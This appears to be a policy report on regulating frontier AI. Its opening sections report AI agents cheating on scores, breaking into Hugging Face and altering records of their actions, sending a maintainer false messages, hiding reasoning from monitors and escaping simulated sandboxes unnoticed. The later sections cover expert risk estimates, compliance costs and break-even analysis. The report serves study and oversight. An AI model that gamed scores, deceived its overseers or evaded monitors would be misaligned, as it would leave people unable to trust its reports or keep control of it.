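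Results also vary widely by model and instructions. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The attacks became much less frequent when researchers specified that anything not listed was out of bounds. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a better score and found rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports. The figure for Astra is based on only 25 scenarios. But this wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of behaviour, which is a reason for regulators to ask each of them for its own results.

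Another objection is that words such as "deceive", "scheme" and "want" suggest a mind with plans of its own, when the system may only be producing the kind of text and actions that training rewarded. This is a fair complaint about many headlines. The evidence fits better with the explanation that training made the July agents take any available route to a passing score than with the idea that they wanted freedom. Some agents altered records of their own actions, for instance, but Wijk and colleagues found that they wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. If this explanation is right, the danger is greatest where tasks are impossible and the scoring is automatic, whereas a regulator should expect escapes everywhere if the agents wanted freedom.

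An AI system's conduct can be harmful whether or not the system has a mind. Mythos 5 targeted a maintainer with false messages from people who did not exist, and those messages would have been just as dangerous to him with no mind behind them. Regulators can avoid the dispute over AI minds by writing rules about what a system does, such as giving false reports to its overseers or continuing after an order to stop.

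### Models are becoming harder to oversee

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes while working, or both, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how monitorability might get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

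One of these is a model's need to write its reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra showed no visible working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's findings. The best earlier result was for problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that depends on written reasoning has less to read if a model can do more without it.

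Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In an OpenAI study published in March 2026, 13 models altered their reasoning as instructed between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Astra later managed 60.9 per cent on reasoning of moderate length, Financial Express reported. These figures measure what models do when researchers ask them to alter their reasoning. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use, and it found that they still struggled to keep things out throughout very long reasoning.

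AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment shows growing ability and weaker oversight, but not that the model would attempt an escape without being told to.

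AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July breach. That is plausible, because the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is less reassuring about later models, which may write less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have had less evidence to assess.

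*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) starts from the same worry and criticizes the companies for moving quickly after the summer to lock agents in without improving their ability to detect a loss of control. A regulator should want evidence on both containment and detection, and should treat any claim about monitoring as applying only to the model on which the developer tested it.

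### The long step from incident to catastrophe

None of these incidents came near the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that American laws treat as catastrophic. People also regained control each time. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had ended all use of the research model by 25 July. Under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the break-in was therefore not a loss of control. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR had reached a similar view of AI companies' internal agents earlier in the year. It found that the agents could secretly start small unauthorised operations, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation.

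Sceptics therefore have a good argument that a catastrophe would require a new kind of behaviour. A system whose only goal is a high test score has no reason to continue once the test is over. To do damage on a national scale, a system would have to keep operating for weeks while skilled people tried to stop it, and find computers to run on after its developer cut it off. No incident so far has involved anything like that.

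The reply is that the gap is closing and nobody knows how quickly. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. AI is also doing more of the work of building its successors. Inc. Russia reported that in August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave more of the checking to other AI systems, and a fault could pass from one generation of models to the next.

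In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham published on 30 November, AISI concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI called this view "highly uncertain" and added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also cautioned, according to Inc. Russia, that shortages of computing power and data could slow progress and that many of the figures came from the developers themselves.

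An agent can also do serious harm without outwitting a whole country. The July agents chose Hugging Face because they expected to find clues there. If they had expected to find clues in a hospital's network, their attempts to get in might have unintentionally disabled equipment that patients needed. Accidental harm like this seems more likely to cause deaths in the next few years than a system that tries to seize power, and regulators can reduce the risk now by controlling what agents connect to.

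A regulator can watch for signs of the larger danger, such as an agent that keeps operating after its developer tries to stop it, obtains its own money or computers, or hides well enough to mislead investigators. Any of these outside a test would be much more alarming than another break-in like July's. If very capable agents were widely used for a few years without such signs, regulators would have good reason to worry less.

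### Why experts' probabilities differ

Surveys of experts produce very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist on AI risk gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent.

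Some of the difference comes from the questions, since extinction is a narrower outcome than a permanent loss of power, and only some questions set a date. People also answer such questions inconsistently. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the figure for the broader question, even though the broader question includes those cases and so should have received an answer at least as high.

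Most of the disagreement comes from where experts start their estimates. Forecasters can base estimates of road accidents on how often they happen, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so each expert has to choose a starting point. Sceptics tend to start from how rarely anything threatens humanity as a whole and how slowly technologies usually spread, while worried experts start from the difficulty of controlling something more capable than its controllers. People who already fear AI are also more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, which may raise the average risk estimate among specialists.

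More discussion does not seem to narrow disagreement about AI risk much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had a worried group and a sceptical group debate for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The two groups were much closer about the very long run, so they disagreed partly about timing.

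A regulator should not average such estimates and treat the result as a measurement, because the average would depend mostly on whom the regulator had invited. People with good credentials can also forecast badly, as biosecurity experts did when they overestimated beginners' success in the Active Site laboratory trial. But the estimates have some use. So many informed people put the risk above 1 per cent that a government would need a positive argument for treating it as zero. A government can also test whether a proposed rule would still be worth having if the sceptics' figure were correct.

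Forecasts about the near future deserve more weight because events can soon prove them wrong. A regulator could ask experts how likely it is that, within a year, an agent will keep running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down, then give more attention to the experts whose forecasts prove accurate. The experts would have to explain what they expected to happen between an incident like July's and a catastrophe, and the regulator would find out within a year whether this had begun.

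## Estimating what a rule costs innovation

Even a regulator who believes the danger is real needs to know what a rule would cost before deciding whether it is worth adopting. For rules on frontier AI, the cost of paperwork is fairly easy to estimate and looks small for the companies concerned. Delays, and work that never gets done because of the rule, could cost much more, but there are no good estimates of either.

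### What to count

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Staff, audits and paperwork | Hours worked and fees paid, from company records |
| Delayed release | Days a finished model waits, multiplied by what users would have gained from it over the older model |
| Products withheld | Launch dates and features in places with and without the rule |
| Firms that never enter | New firms and investment, compared with similar places or industries |
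| Research not done | Abandoned projects, publications, patents and researchers who move away |
| Protective uses lost | Legitimate requests that safeguards refuse, and the repairs or discoveries that come later as a result |

Official estimates tend to count only staff, audits and paperwork, because only these costs appear in a company's accounts. A regulator should count only what the rule adds to existing practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law costs those companies little and adds little protection, except by stopping them from dropping those practices when competition gets harder.

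A cost to one company is not always a cost to society. If a rule delays a developer's model for a month and customers use a rival's instead, the developer may lose a lot of revenue, but the rival gains most of it. Society loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Similarly, a fine moves money from a company to the government without using up any resources.

Regulators can also underestimate what a rule costs if they only ask companies about their losses. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, a rule that kept a useful product off the market would cost the public far more than it cost the developer.

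### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

The best-known figures come from the European Union. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk uses include screening job applicants. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) predicted that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Yet he had used much of the same material as the Commission. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, pointed out that his figures were based on a study it had carried out for the Commission.

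The dispute was mainly about which costs to include. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) explains that Mueller counted a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller also said the total depended on what fraction of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a more recent estimate by the trade group DIGITALEUROPE is €3.3 billion a year, about half of Mueller's annual average.

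Mueller was right that a quality management system could cost a small firm more than its only product is worth. But the 2021 draft of the Act imposed no duties on developers of general-purpose models, so neither his total nor the Commission's figures include costs to frontier developers.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the general-purpose rules then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that five extra staff would spend three months on internal tests, at San Francisco salaries, for about €362,500. Outside evaluators would cost about €101,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. The total came to 1.34 per cent of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4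 million, or 0.07 per cent of an investment of nearly €2 billion.

These percentages somewhat understate the burden of the rules. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as investment in one model, although a developer can use the same chips to train the next. It also left out delay, and it used its results to argue for stricter requirements. But even if the investment were a tenth as large, compliance would still cost less than 1 per cent of the investment in the largest model.

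Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the final Code of Practice. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code says only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for a high-risk system. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements, though he had other concerns about the draft.

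### Estimates for American rules

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations report to it every quarter. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, none of them small. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal before the rule took effect.

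If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that three industry groups considered the total much too low. He also has good reasons to distrust such estimates in general. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

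Rinehart instead asked chatbots to act as a compliance officer. Their estimates for the BIS rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. He did the same for the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that (Rinehart, 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). He took the wide range as a sign that the law was unpredictable, but it may only mean that the chatbots' estimates were unreliable.

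The guesses are still useful as an upper limit, because even the highest is small. At $300 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $843,000, less than 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the fuller duties now begin. The "very large" developers in the FRONTIER Act spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Paperwork costing $1 million a year would be about 0.03 per cent of that spending, and if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would still be only about 3 per cent.

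The total cost of a rule depends more on how many companies it covers than on how many hours each one spends. Rinehart also examined California's privacy rules, where a risk assessment takes an estimated 120 hours, about a third of the BIS figure per company. But up to 52,326 businesses might have to do one, at a cost of $354 million in the first year. Economy-wide totals are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a rule that covers a dozen developers.

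California's official estimate for SB 53 covers costs to the state but not to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the Department of Justice to need eight staff and about $2 million a year under the July 2025 version. A proposed ballot initiative would go much further by creating a commission that could delay increases in AI capability. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) put the commission's running costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would cover through fees, assessments and penalties. The office called the initiative's effect on research and investment in the state "uncertain".

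Measured effects are even scarcer. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months by then, so it evidently had not stopped releases. It is much harder to tell whether the law had slowed them, because nearly all the leading American developers are subject to it, leaving no similar group for comparison.

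### Delay and products withheld

Delay could easily hinder innovation more than paperwork does, depending on which stage of development it interrupts. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and a rule delays each release by a month. If work on the next model continues during the wait, users get each model a month late, but the delay never grows. If the developer cannot start the next model until it has released the last, each cycle takes seven months instead of six. After three and a half years, the developer will have released six models instead of seven, and it will keep falling further behind. A regulator should therefore ask which stage a rule would interrupt, as well as how long the delay would last.

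The value of those days is harder to estimate, because users still have the older model. Economists could use sudden withdrawals, such as that of Anthropic's models in June 2026, to measure how much customers' work suffers.

Companies sometimes withhold a product from one region. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing models from users in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about data protection, not safety. Regulators can count such cases by comparing launch dates across regions, but a company may exaggerate a law's role in its decision or hold a product back to pressure lawmakers.

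Lost protective uses are easier to measure, at least for the developer. When Anthropic corrected Fable 5's biology safeguards, it could count the drop in diverted questions. The drop was large, which suggests that most of the loss had been avoidable. A rule that made developers fear penalties for every dangerous answer, but not for needless refusals, would discourage such corrections.

There is no good estimate of how much research a rule prevents, because nobody can count the projects that researchers would have started without it. SB 53 does not forbid any experiment, so its direct effect on research is probably small. A rule that required approval before training could have a large effect.

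### Data protection and apps

Direct evidence is thin, so people on both sides borrow evidence from other fields. The most striking numbers come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of them to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Google was also removing apps from its store during those years, so the law may not explain every exit.

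In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that after the GDPR, EU companies had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and the average deal was 39.6 per cent smaller. The comparison removes changes that affected both places, but anything that helped only American companies in 2018 would look like harm from the GDPR.

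Frontier AI laws should not have effects of this size. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, and it restricts the use of data that many apps relied on for advertising revenue. SB 53 applies to a handful of companies and does not restrict how they make money. Almost all young companies of the kind Jia and colleagues studied are exempt, though they could still suffer if a large developer withheld a model they had planned to build on.

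The app study shows a weakness in surveys of compliance costs, because such a survey would have reached the developers who stayed in the store but missed those who left or never started.

### French firms near a size threshold

Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used records of French firms and found that fewer of those just below that threshold innovated. These firms also responded less than others when demand for their products rose, presumably because growing would have brought them under the rules. The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules acted like a 2.5 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.4 per cent. The loss was in small improvements, with no comparable fall in radical inventions.

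American AI laws also use size thresholds, but developers have only a weak incentive to stay under $500 million in revenue. If crossing the threshold costs $1 million a year, turning down tens of millions in sales to avoid it would be a very bad business decision. A fast-growing AI company would also cross it within months whatever it did. The French result would become much more relevant if a licence or a long approval process began at the threshold, because the burden of growing could then be large enough to change a company's plans.

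### Drug approval

Economists have studied delay most closely in medicine. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half. Later economists found that research had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline was smaller than in the United States, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

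A later change is more useful to a regulator because it sped up drug reviews without changing the standard for approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that the Food and Drug Administration used to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. Other researchers found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, so hurrying the reviewers did some harm.

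None of this applies to SB 53, which lets a company release a model without permission. For a rule that did require approval, the findings are a good reason to fund enough reviewers from the start. They are less useful for judging the value of faster approval, because most people waiting for a new AI model already have an earlier one, while a patient waiting for a drug may have no other treatment. An open-weight model also cannot be recalled after release, whereas a drug regulator can usually stop sales of a harmful drug.

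### The drone comparison

Opponents of AI rules often point to drones. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* argues that the United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that people in parts of Africa can have blood delivered by drone but that this is illegal in America. Reason gives no data showing that the approvals led to China's dominance.

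Until 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made commercial drone flights very difficult. But its rules covered flying, not manufacturing, and they applied equally to American and Chinese drones flown in the United States. Hobbyists did not need commercial approval, and they bought huge numbers of drones from DJI, a company in Shenzhen. Its main American rival, 3D Robotics, stopped making consumer drones in 2016 after DJI cut its prices. DJI's cheap parts and nearby suppliers explain 3D Robotics' failure better than the FAA's rules do.

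The argument is stronger for deliveries. The Californian company Zipline began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016 but had to wait until 2022 for an FAA certificate to run long-distance commercial deliveries in the United States. Rwanda's roads made the need greater there, but American restrictions on flying drones out of the operator's sight clearly held the company back. But Thierer overstates the case. Drone delivery is legal for certified operators, and UPS began carrying medical samples by drone at a North Carolina hospital in 2019.

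Zipline's experience is a good reason to be cautious about rules that require permission for each new use of a technology. It has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety framework or report an accident, because a company can keep operating while it complies.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Fixed costs weigh more on small firms, so critics suspect that leading developers ask for regulation to keep rivals out. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, accuses lobbyists of using science-fiction fears to win rules that would favour them or suppress open-source AI. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and invests in start-ups. He compares such rules to laws in many American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money. Braiding carries a tiny risk of spreading lice, and he would prefer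 no regulation to that much.

Ng accepted the June 2026 executive order as a reasonable compromise, because AI that finds software flaws poses a real danger until defenders have repaired them, and because sharing models with the government is voluntary. His hair-braiding example works because the risk is small and the people affected are poor. Frontier AI differs on both points, so the example supports exempting small firms more than it supports exempting OpenAI.

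Ferguson made a sharper version of the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that companies seeking both regulation and such an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq reported his warning that this could be seen as "moat digging", and by October the phrase was in the headline of *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Ferguson is hardly neutral about regulation, since he has also called the EU's AI Act "a recipe for killing innovation", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

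He was right to look at the two requests together. If only the leading companies agreed to slow down, smaller rivals would catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders' position only if regulation also held back those rivals. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety.

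Revenue thresholds exempt small firms from the fuller duties in California and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, in New York. This is the usual reply to the charge that SB 53 keeps newcomers out, and it is a good one. The business groups that fought SB 53 complained that it left out small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that such developers could build risky models. They also objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. These complaints suggest that large companies did not expect the law to protect them from new competitors.

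Thresholds that exempt smaller companies protect them less from the effects of broader rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers within a week of the GDPR taking effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the suppliers' market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. Customers may similarly prefer a large AI developer because it has a published safety framework, even if the law does not require one from its smaller rivals. A rule against releasing open weights would do more harm to newcomers that build on them, and a revenue threshold would not help these newcomers if the original developer were above it.

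### How rules might help innovation

Supporters of regulation argue that people will use AI more if they trust it. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems and 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary. But people can want a rule without changing their behaviour because of it, and hundreds of millions took up chatbots before any frontier safety law existed. Trust probably matters more to hospitals and banks, which have to answer for their suppliers' mistakes. No study has shown that SB 53 or the EU's code led such customers to buy AI systems.

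There is better evidence that clear rules help companies already subject to regulation. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of medical device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than those that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay, and waiting times fell once the regulator had published objective guidelines. A frontier developer dealing with a new agency could expect similar gains from knowing in advance which tests it must pass. Stern's finding supports clear rules over vague ones, but it does not show that companies innovate more with rules than without them.

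Anthropic made a related argument for SB 53. It wrote that without a common duty to disclose, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Such a duty lets a company be careful without falling behind, but this benefit depends on the rule covering all serious competitors, including foreign ones.

A disaster can also set back an industry. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures cost Germany about $12 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution from the coal plants that replaced nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is a weaker example, because utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before it happened.

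AI has already had a small version of this. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Reason called it a possible knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Anyone who dislikes hasty laws has a reason to support a modest rule that makes such incidents less likely. A regulator can count avoiding hasty laws as a benefit to innovation, but only if the rule prevents accidents. To avoid double counting, the regulator should count the lives and property saved as safety benefits and include here only the extra loss that an overreaction would cause, such as the closing of sound reactors.

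## Comparing a rare disaster with a regular cost

A rule on frontier AI has a cost every year, but the disaster it guards against may never happen. Economists usually compare the two by calculating the disaster's expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A disaster that would cost $50 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $500 million a year. A rule that halved the chance would save $250 million a year on average, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that.

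Under a 1993 executive order, US agencies can normally adopt a rule only if they have good reason to think its benefits justify its costs. This comparison works well for road safety, because officials can estimate the risk from tens of thousands of deaths a year. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and the median estimates of worried and sceptical experts differ by a factor of more than 100. The estimate a regulator chooses therefore largely determines whether a rule appears justified.

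### Giving deaths a money value

Economists compare deaths with compliance costs using the "value of a statistical life", which they work out from the small risks people accept. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work this year in return for $1,000 more in pay. Together they accept $10 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies now routinely use a figure of $10 million or more. The figure measures what people will pay to make a small risk slightly smaller, not a sum for which anyone would agree to certain death.

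The method used to value deaths and injuries makes a large difference to the result. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, valued a death at either $3 million or $6 million, then typical figures for the transport and environment agencies. Counting only medical care and lost work would have given about $1.1 million. Injuries are even harder to value. Wage studies gave a single figure of $79,000 for every injury above the most minor, while a method based on quality of life gave $2.4 million for a permanently disabling one.

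If each death is valued at $10 million, 51 deaths come to $510 million, so the casualty minimum in American AI laws is worth about half as much as the alternative minimum of $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 5,000 people would cost $50 billion, and one that killed 100,000 would cost $1 trillion, before counting any damage to buildings.

### Break-even analysis in homeland security

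In break-even analysis, the regulator works out how likely a disaster would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost, then considers whether that likelihood is plausible, instead of estimating the probability directly. The White House budget office recommends the method when an agency cannot put a money value on most of a rule's benefits, which is often the case for homeland security agencies. John Graham, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under George W. Bush, said that "a more practical and 'soft' test" would apply to these agencies' rules, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy*.

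LaTourrette and Willis applied break-even analysis to a plan to make people carry a passport or similar card when entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico. They used an insurance industry model to estimate the country's expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. They divided the plan's yearly cost by those losses and found that the plan would have to reduce total terrorism losses by 7 to 13 per cent to break even. If the true risk were half as large, the plan would have to reduce losses by 14 to 26 per cent.

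This result is useful because it gives a clear reason to oppose the plan to anyone who doubts that passport checks at land borders would prevent a tenth of all terrorism. The estimate also somewhat understated the plan's benefits, because the insurance model left out losses that commercial policies do not usually cover, such as damage to government buildings.

In November 2024 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used a looser version of the break-even test for proposed cybersecurity rules on railways and pipelines. It expected the rules to cost about $308 million a year, including $98 million for freight railways. TSA calculated that the freight rail rules would break even if they prevented one $1 billion incident every ten years, or one $20 billion incident every 204 years. It listed the benefits as "Not Quantified" and concluded that they were likely to justify the costs.

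That conclusion does not follow from the calculation. To judge whether the rule is worthwhile from a figure of one incident in ten years, readers need to know whether such attacks happen every five years or every five hundred, and what share of them the rule would stop. LaTourrette and Willis warned in 2007 about the problem of not knowing how often attacks happen, and about attackers who respond to better security by choosing another target. Similarly, a terrorist refused by one chatbot may turn to an open-weight model, so the risk may fall much less than the number of dangerous answers from the regulated product.

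In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the United States had increased its domestic homeland security spending by more than $1 trillion in the decade after the attacks of September 2001. In an abstract reproduced by Schneier (2011) in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, they accused officials of neglecting probability by concentrating on worst cases and exaggerating what terrorists could do. They argued in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that the difficulty of weighing costs against rare disasters was a poor excuse for not doing it, because the regulators of nuclear power and aviation do it routinely.

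Mueller and Stewart then did their own break-even analysis, which they explained in Slate as working out how many attacks would have to take place to justify the spending. They found that the spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, each the size of the failed Times Square car bombing in 2010. Officials could reply that attacks are rare because of the spending, but it is hard to believe that it stopped four a day. The choice of attack matters more, because the Times Square bombing would have been a fairly small disaster, and preventing far fewer attacks on the scale of September 2001 would justify the same money.

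### A worked example

Suppose a rule on frontier AI costs C a year and cuts the yearly probability of a disaster, p, by a fraction r. If the disaster would cause a loss of L, the rule saves r × p × L a year on average. It breaks even when this saving equals C, so the break-even probability is p = C/(rL). The table uses illustrative figures, including a cost of $200 million a year.

| Loss from the disaster | Equivalent in deaths, at $10 million each | Break-even yearly probability if r is 20% | Break-even yearly probability if r is 2% |
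|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | 100% | Cannot break even |
| $50 billion | 5,000 | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Even if this rule prevented a fifth of $1 billion disasters, it would be worth its cost only if such a disaster were otherwise certain every year. The case for a rule this expensive therefore depends on disasters far larger than the $1 billion minimum in American law, and legislators who support one should describe the disasters they have in mind. A cheaper rule is easier to defend. If a dozen developers each spent $1 million a year on paperwork, which is within the range of rough estimates for disclosure laws, a rule that prevented a fifth of $1 billion disasters would break even if the yearly chance of one were 6 per cent.

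The least known figure is r, because nobody has measured how much a published safety framework or a yearly audit reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Uplift trials can show whether a safeguard makes a model less helpful to an attacker, but not how many attacks it prevents. Experts have estimated p, and past wars and epidemics offer some guide to L. If companies would have taken the same precautions without the rule, r is close to zero and the rule is a waste of money, however likely the disaster is.

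A government can use the formula to test a rule against the sceptics' estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 60,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. If the catastrophe killed every American, the loss at $10 million a life would be $3.4 quadrillion, and the expected loss would be about $54 billion a year. A $200 million rule would only have to remove 0.4 per cent of that risk to justify its cost. A person can therefore accept the sceptics' probability and still support the rule, but would need some reason to think the rule reduces the risk by even that much.

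### The FRONTIER Act's benefit and risk standard

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require very large developers to have "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this is the benchmark for the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that would assess these developers. An IVO would report at least every six months and recommend any corrective actions needed to meet it. The IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the benchmark.

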